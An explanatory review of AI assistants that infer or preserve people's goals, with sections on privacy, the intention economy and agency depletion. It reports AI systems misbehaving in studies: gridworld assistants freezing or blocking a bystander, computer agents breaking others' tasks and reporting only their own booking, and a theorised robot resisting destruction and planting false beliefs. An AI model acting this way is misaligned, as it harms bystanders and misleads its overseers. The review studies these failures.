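Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, 100 for each of four levels of ability. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took efficient routes to their goals and got a new goal on arriving. The researchers trained one assistant to get the user to their goal and another to maximise the user's empowerment. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

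| What the assistant could do | Helps the user reach their goal | Maximises the user's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 49% | 43% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 61% | 56% |
| Move any box on the grid | 58% | 31% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 96% | 27% |

The two assistants differed significantly only at the two higher levels of ability. The 96 per cent figure comes from the test in which the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that could get in the user's way, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its lower score may therefore be partly due to that assumption,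 and not only to the aim of preserving options.

The other percentages, which range from 43 to 61 per cent, are weak evidence of a general tendency to harm the bystander. The study counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would still come out slightly worse than the reference in about half the layouts by chance. The layouts also weren't typical rooms. The program that generated them boxed in the user at the start and was designed to keep the other boxes off the bystander's route, so the bystander had more empowerment to lose.

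Using a random assistant as the reference also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user never needed that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so leaving it there counts as disempowerment, though it would not if the reference were no assistant. When freezing is possible, a random assistant will also sometimes freeze the bystander. This lowers the level of bystander empowerment that the trained assistant is compared with, so the harm is worse than either the 96 per cent or the 27 per cent figure suggests.

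Other failures involved more active obstruction. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them shoved some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. Neither assistant's reward penalised these actions.

The paper calls the goal-directed assistant's objective "goal inference", but an appendix explains that the assistant could observe the user's goal directly, so it didn't have to infer it from behaviour. The result therefore shows that a perfect estimate of the user's goal doesn't protect anyone else. The study didn't test whether an estimate of the bystander's goal would, because no condition included an assistant that inferred it. An obvious next experiment would give the assistant a posterior over the bystander's goals and a loss-only penalty, and run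 it on the same 400 layouts.

Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which doesn't require knowing anyone's goals. They tested this on 110 layouts where each agent had to pick up a key before its goal would count. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight and offered no principle for choosing other weights. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which would be difficult in a crowd.

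Bystanders can lose more than the ability to move around. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, describes effects on other people that include distraction, arguments and damage to their reputation. Measuring empowerment on a grid or listing the objects in a kitchen would not capture these effects.

### Preserving options without inferring goals

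If empowerment can measure harm without reference to anyone's goal, a designer might use it to avoid inferring goals. In 2020, Du and colleagues built an assistant that increased a person's empowerment instead of guessing what they wanted. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the assistant estimated empowerment from how widely the end states varied when the person acted at random. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that this approach sometimes worked better than inferring the goal and helping with it. In 2024, Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a similar quantity, which made the approach easier to scale.

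Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, note that such work mostly used simple grids and video games, and apply the idea to an assistant that suggests code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The new assistant learns to write only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer:

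1. Take a program that a person wrote and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the person's actual next words were, and multiply the probabilities together one word at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.65 after three words and 0.19 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words.

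In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to the alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent less of the code they had accepted. Some of the higher acceptance is to be expected from an assistant that sticks to obvious code, but the preference and the smaller amount of deleted code suggest that it was also more useful. The method still needs a model that can predict what a programmer will write next, and it works by stopping when that prediction becomes uncertain.

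Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power more directly, by how many goals she could attain:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

C(g) is the probability that the woman would attain goal g if she tried, discounted for delay. Squaring it makes two goals she is certain to attain count for more than four she has an even chance of attaining. If she can certainly reach the kettle, the sink and the fridge, her power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits (ignoring the discount). If the robot blocks any one of them, her power falls to 1 bit.

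This measure allows for people's mistakes, which the basic measure of empowerment does not. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer her as many options as possible, but someone who chooses imperfectly gets what she wants less often when there are very many. Under noisy rationality, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or roughly six at β = 2. They also calculate that the robot would sometimes ask her to confirm an instruction, in case she gave it by mistake.

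An earlier version of the measure was tested on a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the place she wanted to reach. The robot wasn't told where she wanted to go and didn't infer it. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a good example of help without inference, but the case was easy because only one person was present and opening the door served nearly every goal she could have had.

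In the kitchen, because the measure ignores her actual goal, blocking the kettle lowers her power by 0.58 bits, the same as blocking the fridge, even if she is reaching for the kettle. A robot that had to block something would therefore have no reason to choose the fridge. Krakovna and colleagues also object that empowerment can stay the same when someone loses one option and gains another. If the robot blocked the kettle but opened up a cupboard she never uses, it could appear to have done no harm.

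However, counting options can protect a goal nobody thought of, such as fetching the glasses from the shelf just past the kettle. A robot that tried to keep every part of the floor accessible would also have a reason to leave the space in front of that shelf clear.

Heitzig and Potham don't have their robot infer people's actual goals, because goals change and, as Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, behaviour alone can't identify them. The robot omits only the part of inverse planning that computes a posterior over goals. It still needs a model of how someone with each possible goal would act, including how often she would make mistakes.

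They also suggest a compromise, which is to weight each goal by its inferred probability:

power = log₂ Σ P(g) × C(g)²

Before the woman moves, with equal priors, blocking either the kettle or the fridge would lower this measure by 0.58 bits. After her first step to the left, blocking the kettle would lower it by 1.69 bits and blocking the fridge by only 0.14. The robot therefore starts by protecting everything equally and protects the kettle more as the evidence builds. A designer could also set a minimum weight for every accessible place, so that the robot would still protect the shelf with the glasses even if it were confident in the wrong goal. This seems the most promising approach for a kitchen, but Heitzig and Potham only propose the weighting, and neither paper tests it.

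Preserving people's options doesn't make a machine safe in every respect. According to Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot with their objective would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate.

### When people's goals conflict

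With two people in the kitchen, the robot may be unable to keep everyone's goals achievable. Suppose it has to leave its basket either by the kettle, which would lower the woman's expected value from 10 to 6, or by the sink, which would lower a man's from 5 to 3. If the robot maximises the sum of their values, it should leave the basket by the sink, because the total loss would be 2 instead of 4. If it protects whoever ends up worst off, it should leave the basket by the kettle, because the lower of the two values would be 5 instead of 3.

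Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give formulas for both policies. Each person i has a caring coefficient αᵢ and a separate set of possible value functions. In place of α₂ × F(s′), the agent receives either

Σᵢ αᵢ × (person i's expected value)

or the smallest αᵢ × (person i's expected value). Taking the smallest protects the worst-off person, but unlike the worst-case rule it still uses the probability of each of that person's goals.

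The coefficients can determine whose goals the agent favours. In one simulation, a woman has a garden on the shortest path to an exit, and she loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the agent doesn't care about her, it walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1 for her, it walks round. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third person, whose coefficient is 1 in every case, to take the long way.

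In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) apply the same reward to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should leave some milk for others and avoid contaminating food for a student with a severe allergy. They suggest giving more weight to people with lower expected values, or letting the members of a group vote on what the group values. These are choices about fairness, which better estimates of people's goals wouldn't settle.

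Comparing people's values is also difficult, because one person's 10 points may not mean the same as another's. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using the probability of attaining a goal, which always lies between 0 and 1. They then combine people's power so that those with the fewest options count most:

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power of each person)

Suppose two people each have two guaranteed options. If the robot takes away one person's ability to choose between their two, no number of new options for the other person can make up for it. This is a strong safeguard against favouring the powerful. But every goal counts equally, so a wish for biscuits has the same weight as a need for medicine.

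An agent must also act on what it knows about other people's tasks. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 language models working as computer agents. In each of 268 cases, the agent's task needed something that another task was already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task and broke the other one. The rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max, both working through the same software. In one case, an agent cancelled a team's regular meeting to book the room for a client, and reported only that it had made the booking.

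Most of the deliberate interference happened in runs where the agents had recognised the conflict. A model that reviewed the records found that the agents had explicitly recognised it in 64.7 per cent of runs, and that they deliberately interfered in 68.5 per cent of those, compared with 36.1 per cent of the rest. Recognising the conflict clearly wasn't enough to prevent interference, though it probably didn't cause it either, since an agent usually has to find out what is in its way before it can remove it.

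Asking the agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of broken tasks only to 38.2 per cent. Xie and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do, through tighter permissions, quotas and tools that check who owns a task. They designed every case to contain a conflict, so the rates don't show how often agents break existing tasks in ordinary use.

They also say that when two tasks are incompatible, the agent should explain the problem and let the user decide. That is much better than the agent acting alone, but it still gives no say to bystanders, such as the team whose meeting is at stake.

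### Harmful goals

None of these formulas distinguishes good goals from bad ones, so a robot that raises everyone's expected value will also help a burglar. Suppose a man is waiting at the back door, and the robot estimates a 0.95 probability that he is a neighbour and a 0.05 probability that he is a burglar. Opening the door is worth 10 points to him either way, but would lower the householder's value by 500 if he is a burglar. Opening the door scores +10 if the robot counts only the man's value, but 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15 if it also counts the householder's, so the robot should keep the door shut. As well as correctly inferring what the man wants, the robot therefore has to count the value to everyone his goal would affect, even people who aren't there to observe.

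A robot that only avoids causing losses has an easier decision. If its baseline is doing nothing, leaving the door shut makes the man no worse off than he would have been without the robot, so the robot incurs no penalty. This is a good reason to require less of a robot around strangers than around its user. But the same rule would penalise the robot for obstructing a burglar who was already inside, unless it also counted the householder's losses.

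Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they probably won't, and to be even more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis or an experiment. The robot would have to estimate what the person is likely to do with those means, which it can't do by counting options.

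## Privacy, manipulation and the loss of choice

A robot has to watch the woman in the kitchen to keep the kettle clear for her. Over a few weeks it could learn when she gets up, how steadily she walks and how often she forgets what she came in for. Whoever controls the robot could use that knowledge in ways she wouldn't agree to. A robot that acts on her intentions every day may also gradually change them, even if nobody means it to.

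### Watching people to understand them

*New AI That Detects Body Language And Eye Contact At Las Vegas*, an August 2026 article on the US car news site Jalopnik, described cameras at 16 intersections that read pedestrians' body movements and facial expressions to tell who wanted to cross. The article seems to merge two projects. The announcement by the manufacturer, ISS, *Las Vegas pilots SecurOS® Soffit to enhance pedestrian safety near historic Fremont* (2026), covers a single crossing, where software detects approaching pedestrians and a moving light follows them across the road. It doesn't mention faces. The trade magazine Traffic Technology Today also reported only one site.

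The 16 intersections belong to a separate pilot, which the city outlined in *City To Test New Safety Technology* (2024) and will pay for with a $1.4 million federal grant. According to KTNV's *Las Vegas tests AI technology to improve pedestrian safety at Fremont Street*, a local television report from February 2026, the pilot's sensors will count the people waiting and give them longer to cross. So the evidence that Las Vegas reads anyone's body language is weak. Detecting that someone is standing at a crossing takes much less observation than working out what they intend.

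Even the simpler systems observe people without their consent. Jalopnik objects that residents never voted for the ISS cameras, and that the company, which also sells facial recognition, hasn't explained what data it keeps. City engineers say that the 16 signals will receive counts without anyone recording or storing video, according to Hoodline's *Vegas Bets On AI Smart Signals To Tame Wild Fremont Crossings* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story. But the mayor confirmed to KTNV that the technology, which gives pedestrians more time to cross, can also detect jaywalkers. It could therefore help the city fine them, though nothing suggests that the city plans to do so.

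Drivers watch pedestrians all the time without asking permission, and a car that didn't predict a pedestrian's path would be more dangerous, as the Tempe crash showed. But a driver soon forgets most of the people she passes, whereas a network of cameras can keep a record of each one and combine it with other records. It's reasonable for a car to track a pedestrian, but she can ask for the data to be deleted once the car has passed.

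Smart glasses create the same problem indoors. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial smart glasses have cameras of 12 to 16 megapixels, and that some can recognise a face and bring up a contact card. Of the 12 products it compares, 11 use a named cloud AI service, because the largest AI models need more computing power than glasses can carry. The paper warns that richer sensing raises privacy concerns for bystanders as well as wearers. If a visitor wears a pair into the kitchen, the glasses can film the woman even though only the visitor has accepted the terms of service.

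An assistant can see almost everything a person does on a computer. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, an assistant that continuously captures the user's screen. After each batch of screenshots, a model writes down what the user did, her likely immediate goal, whether to offer help, and why. Coco keeps these notes and periodically condenses them into general statements about her habits. It learns when to interrupt from which offers she accepts and which she dismisses. In a week-long study with ten people, its F1 score for timing rose from 0.199 to 0.515.

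That is a real improvement, and it depended on watching people for longer. An employer could use the same notes to see how often someone gets stuck. The notes could also describe colleagues whose messages appeared on that person's screen. Shao and colleagues built their large-scale benchmark from synthetic data, partly to avoid collecting sensitive records of real activity.

### What European law forbids

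Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't appear to cover a factory robot that predicts which part a worker will pick up, because the robot infers her intention rather than her emotions. It would cover a camera that checked whether she looked bored.

But the Act does cover some systems that infer intentions. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which includes data obtained by processing images of someone's face or measurements of how they move. The ban mentions only emotions, but other rules use the wider definition. One of these, originally due to start in August 2026, requires organisations that use such systems to tell the people exposed to them. A robot that infers goals from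 gaze or gait could fall under that rule even where the ban doesn't apply.

An assistant that infers goals from the words in a document is probably outside both rules, because the words aren't biometric data, though general data protection law still applies to it. The Act therefore limits software that analyses a worker's facial expressions more tightly than software that analyses her email, although the email may reveal much more about what she plans to do.

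### Using an estimate against someone

Better inference makes a robot more effective whether it is trying to help a person or hinder her. Suppose a robot has to block the kettle, the sink or the fridge after the woman's first step to the left. A considerate robot will choose the fridge and get in her way 9 per cent of the time, while a hostile one will choose the kettle and get in her way 69 per cent of the time. Without an estimate of where she is going, either robot would get in her way a third of the time. In Ullman and colleagues' formula for helping, the two robots differ by a minus sign in front of the other person's reward.

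People are more likely to encounter a company that profits from predicting what they will do than a robot that tries to thwart them. Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* that such companies will build a market in people's intentions. While the existing attention economy sells advertisers a chance to be seen, companies in an intention economy would sell forecasts of what people will buy, book or vote for, and the means to influence them before they decide.

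Chaudhary and Penn argue that people tell conversational assistants about plans they would never type into a search box. Language models can use what a person tells them to forecast what she will do, and can also adapt their tone and timing to her. They argue that a company with both the forecast and the conversation can sell the chance to influence her decision before she makes it. As evidence of commercial interest, they point to OpenAI's 2023 appeal for data that expresses human intention and to Apple's tools for letting apps predict what a user will do next.

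An example with invented numbers shows how someone could lose out. Suppose half of an airline's customers must fly on Friday and would pay £100, while the rest would pay only £60. If the airline can't tell them apart, it earns most by charging everyone £60. If it can estimate the probability p that a customer has to fly, charging that customer £100 earns £100p on average, which is more than £60 when p is above 0.6. A woman who tells the airline's assistant that she is going to a funeral raises p to perhaps 0.95, so the airline charges her £100. She still gets to the funeral, so a measure of whether people can reach their goals would show no harm, but she has paid £40 more because the assistant inferred that she had to fly.

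Some of what Chaudhary and Penn predicted has since happened. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts from that December. Meta said, for example, that someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots. This shows that companies now use conversations to guess what people will buy, but it doesn't show that they auction forecasts of individual decisions or steer people towards choices they would otherwise have rejected.

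The evidence on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. But in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation mattered much less than how developers trained and prompted the model. Neither study gave the model an estimate of what the person was planning to do. Knowing when someone is about to decide could be more useful to a persuader than knowing their age, but this is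 still a guess.

Intent data could also work in customers' favour. In 2012 the writer Doc Searls used the phrase "intention economy" for a market where buyers announce what they want and sellers compete to provide it. The woman flying to the funeral would do well in that market if her assistant asked five airlines for a price without telling them why she was travelling. Whether intent data helps customers therefore depends largely on whom the assistant works for. The AI Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an extra £40 on a ticket probably wouldn't qualify.

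### Whether serving people's intentions can narrow them

Suppose nobody is hostile and the assistant honestly tries to do what its user wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that she can still end up with fewer real choices. *Position* (2024), the conference version of their argument, states that even truthful systems aligned solely to human intent are insufficient. The argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

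1. Developers judge a system by how well its actions match what people intend.
2. The system's actions also influence what people intend later.
3. People can feel in control while something else shapes their choices, so they may not notice or object.
4. Nothing in human biology or psychology reliably stops this influence from building up.
5. A system can therefore match people's intentions perfectly while the range of things they might intend shrinks.

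The second step is hard to deny, since advertising depends on it. The third is plausible too, but it shows only that people might not notice a loss of control. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. In a LessWrong discussion of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a co-author makes the same claim, that human values are flexible and biology sets no hard limit on how far they can be depleted.

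A small model shows why this step matters so much. Suppose the woman likes tea, coffee and juice equally, and an assistant has one of them ready each morning. It happens to begin with tea, and each day's tea makes tea 0.05 points more attractive to her. With β = 1, the probability that she wants tea after n days is

P(tea) = exp(0.05n) / (exp(0.05n) + 2)

This rises from 0.33 to 0.69 after 30 days and 0.91 after 60. The assistant's estimate may be well calibrated throughout, and the assistant gives her what she wants more and more often. All three drinks are still in the cupboard, so Heitzig and Potham's measure of her power stays at 1.58 bits. The first day's change is about one percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice.

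Suppose instead that a tenth of the accumulated habit fades each day. The extra attraction of tea then never exceeds 0.5 points, and the probability that she wants tea levels off at about 0.45. A designer could get the same result by limiting the assistant's total influence to 0.5 points. Similarly, in toy simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, a tiny nudge from an AI eventually left only one option, and a hard limit prevented this. But we can't tell from these simulations which version describes people. Finding out would take a study that follows people for months, with and without an assistant, and measures whether their choices narrow and whether they recover afterwards.

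The assistant in this example has no incentive to change her tastes, but training could give it one. If it gets a point for every correct guess, it averages 0.91 points a day with a woman who nearly always wants tea and 0.33 with a woman who has no favourite. In Laidlaw and colleagues' assistance games, the reward instead depends on a goal that the person has from the start, so the assistant gains nothing by replacing it. The argument is therefore stronger against systems that learn from later approval or predictable behaviour than against all systems that infer intentions. Holding the goal fixed has a drawback, though, because people often change their minds for good reasons.

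*Position* proposes preserving long-term human agency as an explicit aim, separate from matching people's intentions. Before acting, a system would estimate how the interaction will affect the person's ability to choose later. But people narrow their own options all the time, and often rightly. Someone who buys a house, has a child or gives up smoking closes off other futures, and every intention involves some commitment. An assistant that resisted all such choices would obstruct the plans it was supposed to support, and it would need to know a great deal about the person's life to judge those plans.

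A more workable target is a narrowing of options that the system caused and the person didn't choose. The assistant could sometimes offer all three drinks with equal effort, and its developers could compare its users with similar people who never had it. On this reading, Mitelut and colleagues have shown that matching intent doesn't guarantee freedom of choice, but not that it will usually reduce that freedom.

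### What the safeguards can do

Consent works best for a user who can refuse without losing much. An employee whose manager installs a screen-reading assistant may not feel free to say no, and the woman in the doorway can't consent to a robot she hasn't noticed. Consent therefore can't be the main protection for bystanders, so the system has to observe and remember less by default.

Processing data on the user's device protects privacy only partly. Shao and colleagues designed Coco's observer to run locally so that raw screenshots never leave the user's machine, and showed that a single high-end consumer computer can do this. But when Coco decides to help, it passes its notes to a second agent, which can also search the stored record. If that agent ran on a remote server, the user's inferred goals could leave the machine even if the screenshots didn't. Local processing also doesn't protect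 the user from someone who controls the device, such as an employer or an abusive partner.

Deleting data limits later misuse, and a kitchen robot needs to keep little of it. Masters and Sardina's ranking of goals requires only a person's starting and current positions, so the robot could discard its video at once and both positions when she leaves. It shouldn't delete the positions too soon, which was the mistake the software in Tempe made. Testers need longer recordings to check calibration, but they can collect these from volunteers instead of keeping everyone's.

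A deletion rule should cover inferred goals and habits as well as the recordings behind them. If a system deletes its screenshots but keeps the note "Often gets stuck on spreadsheets", it keeps a conclusion that may matter more to the person than the screenshots did.

Coarser estimates can protect privacy without making the robot less safe. When the woman filled the kettle, she might have wanted tea, coffee, soup or something else. With the probabilities used earlier, recording which of the four she wanted would reveal 1.9 bits of information on average, while recording only whether she needed the kettle would reveal about 0.5. The coarse estimate is enough to keep the robot out of her way. The robot would need the finer estimate to fetch her milk, which is a reason to make fetching an option she turns on. Even coarse records reveal more as they accumulate, since a log of when someone uses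 the kettle shows when she is at home.

The remaining safeguard is a way to correct or refuse the guess. Suppose the robot shows that it gives the kettle a probability of 0.89, and the user has a "wrong" button that she is 50 times as likely to press if the guess is wrong as if it is right. One press lowers the probability to 0.14. A user can correct an assistant this way if it treats her correction as strong evidence. Shao and colleagues worried that Coco would learn to stay silent if it learned only from accepted and dismissed offers, so it also searches past activity for moments when the user seemed to need help and counts its silence at those moments as a mistake. They acknowledge that these are possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences. A person who wants to be left alone should be able to switch that search off.

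If the woman tells the robot to stop guessing her intentions, rather than correcting a guess, it shouldn't treat her refusal as a clue to what she is hiding. It can still avoid hitting her by keeping clear of everywhere she could reach before it stops. In a kitchen, this mostly makes the robot slower. A car that did the same for every pedestrian on a busy road might hardly move, so people there can't all opt out of being predicted, but they can reasonably demand that the car delete its data about them.
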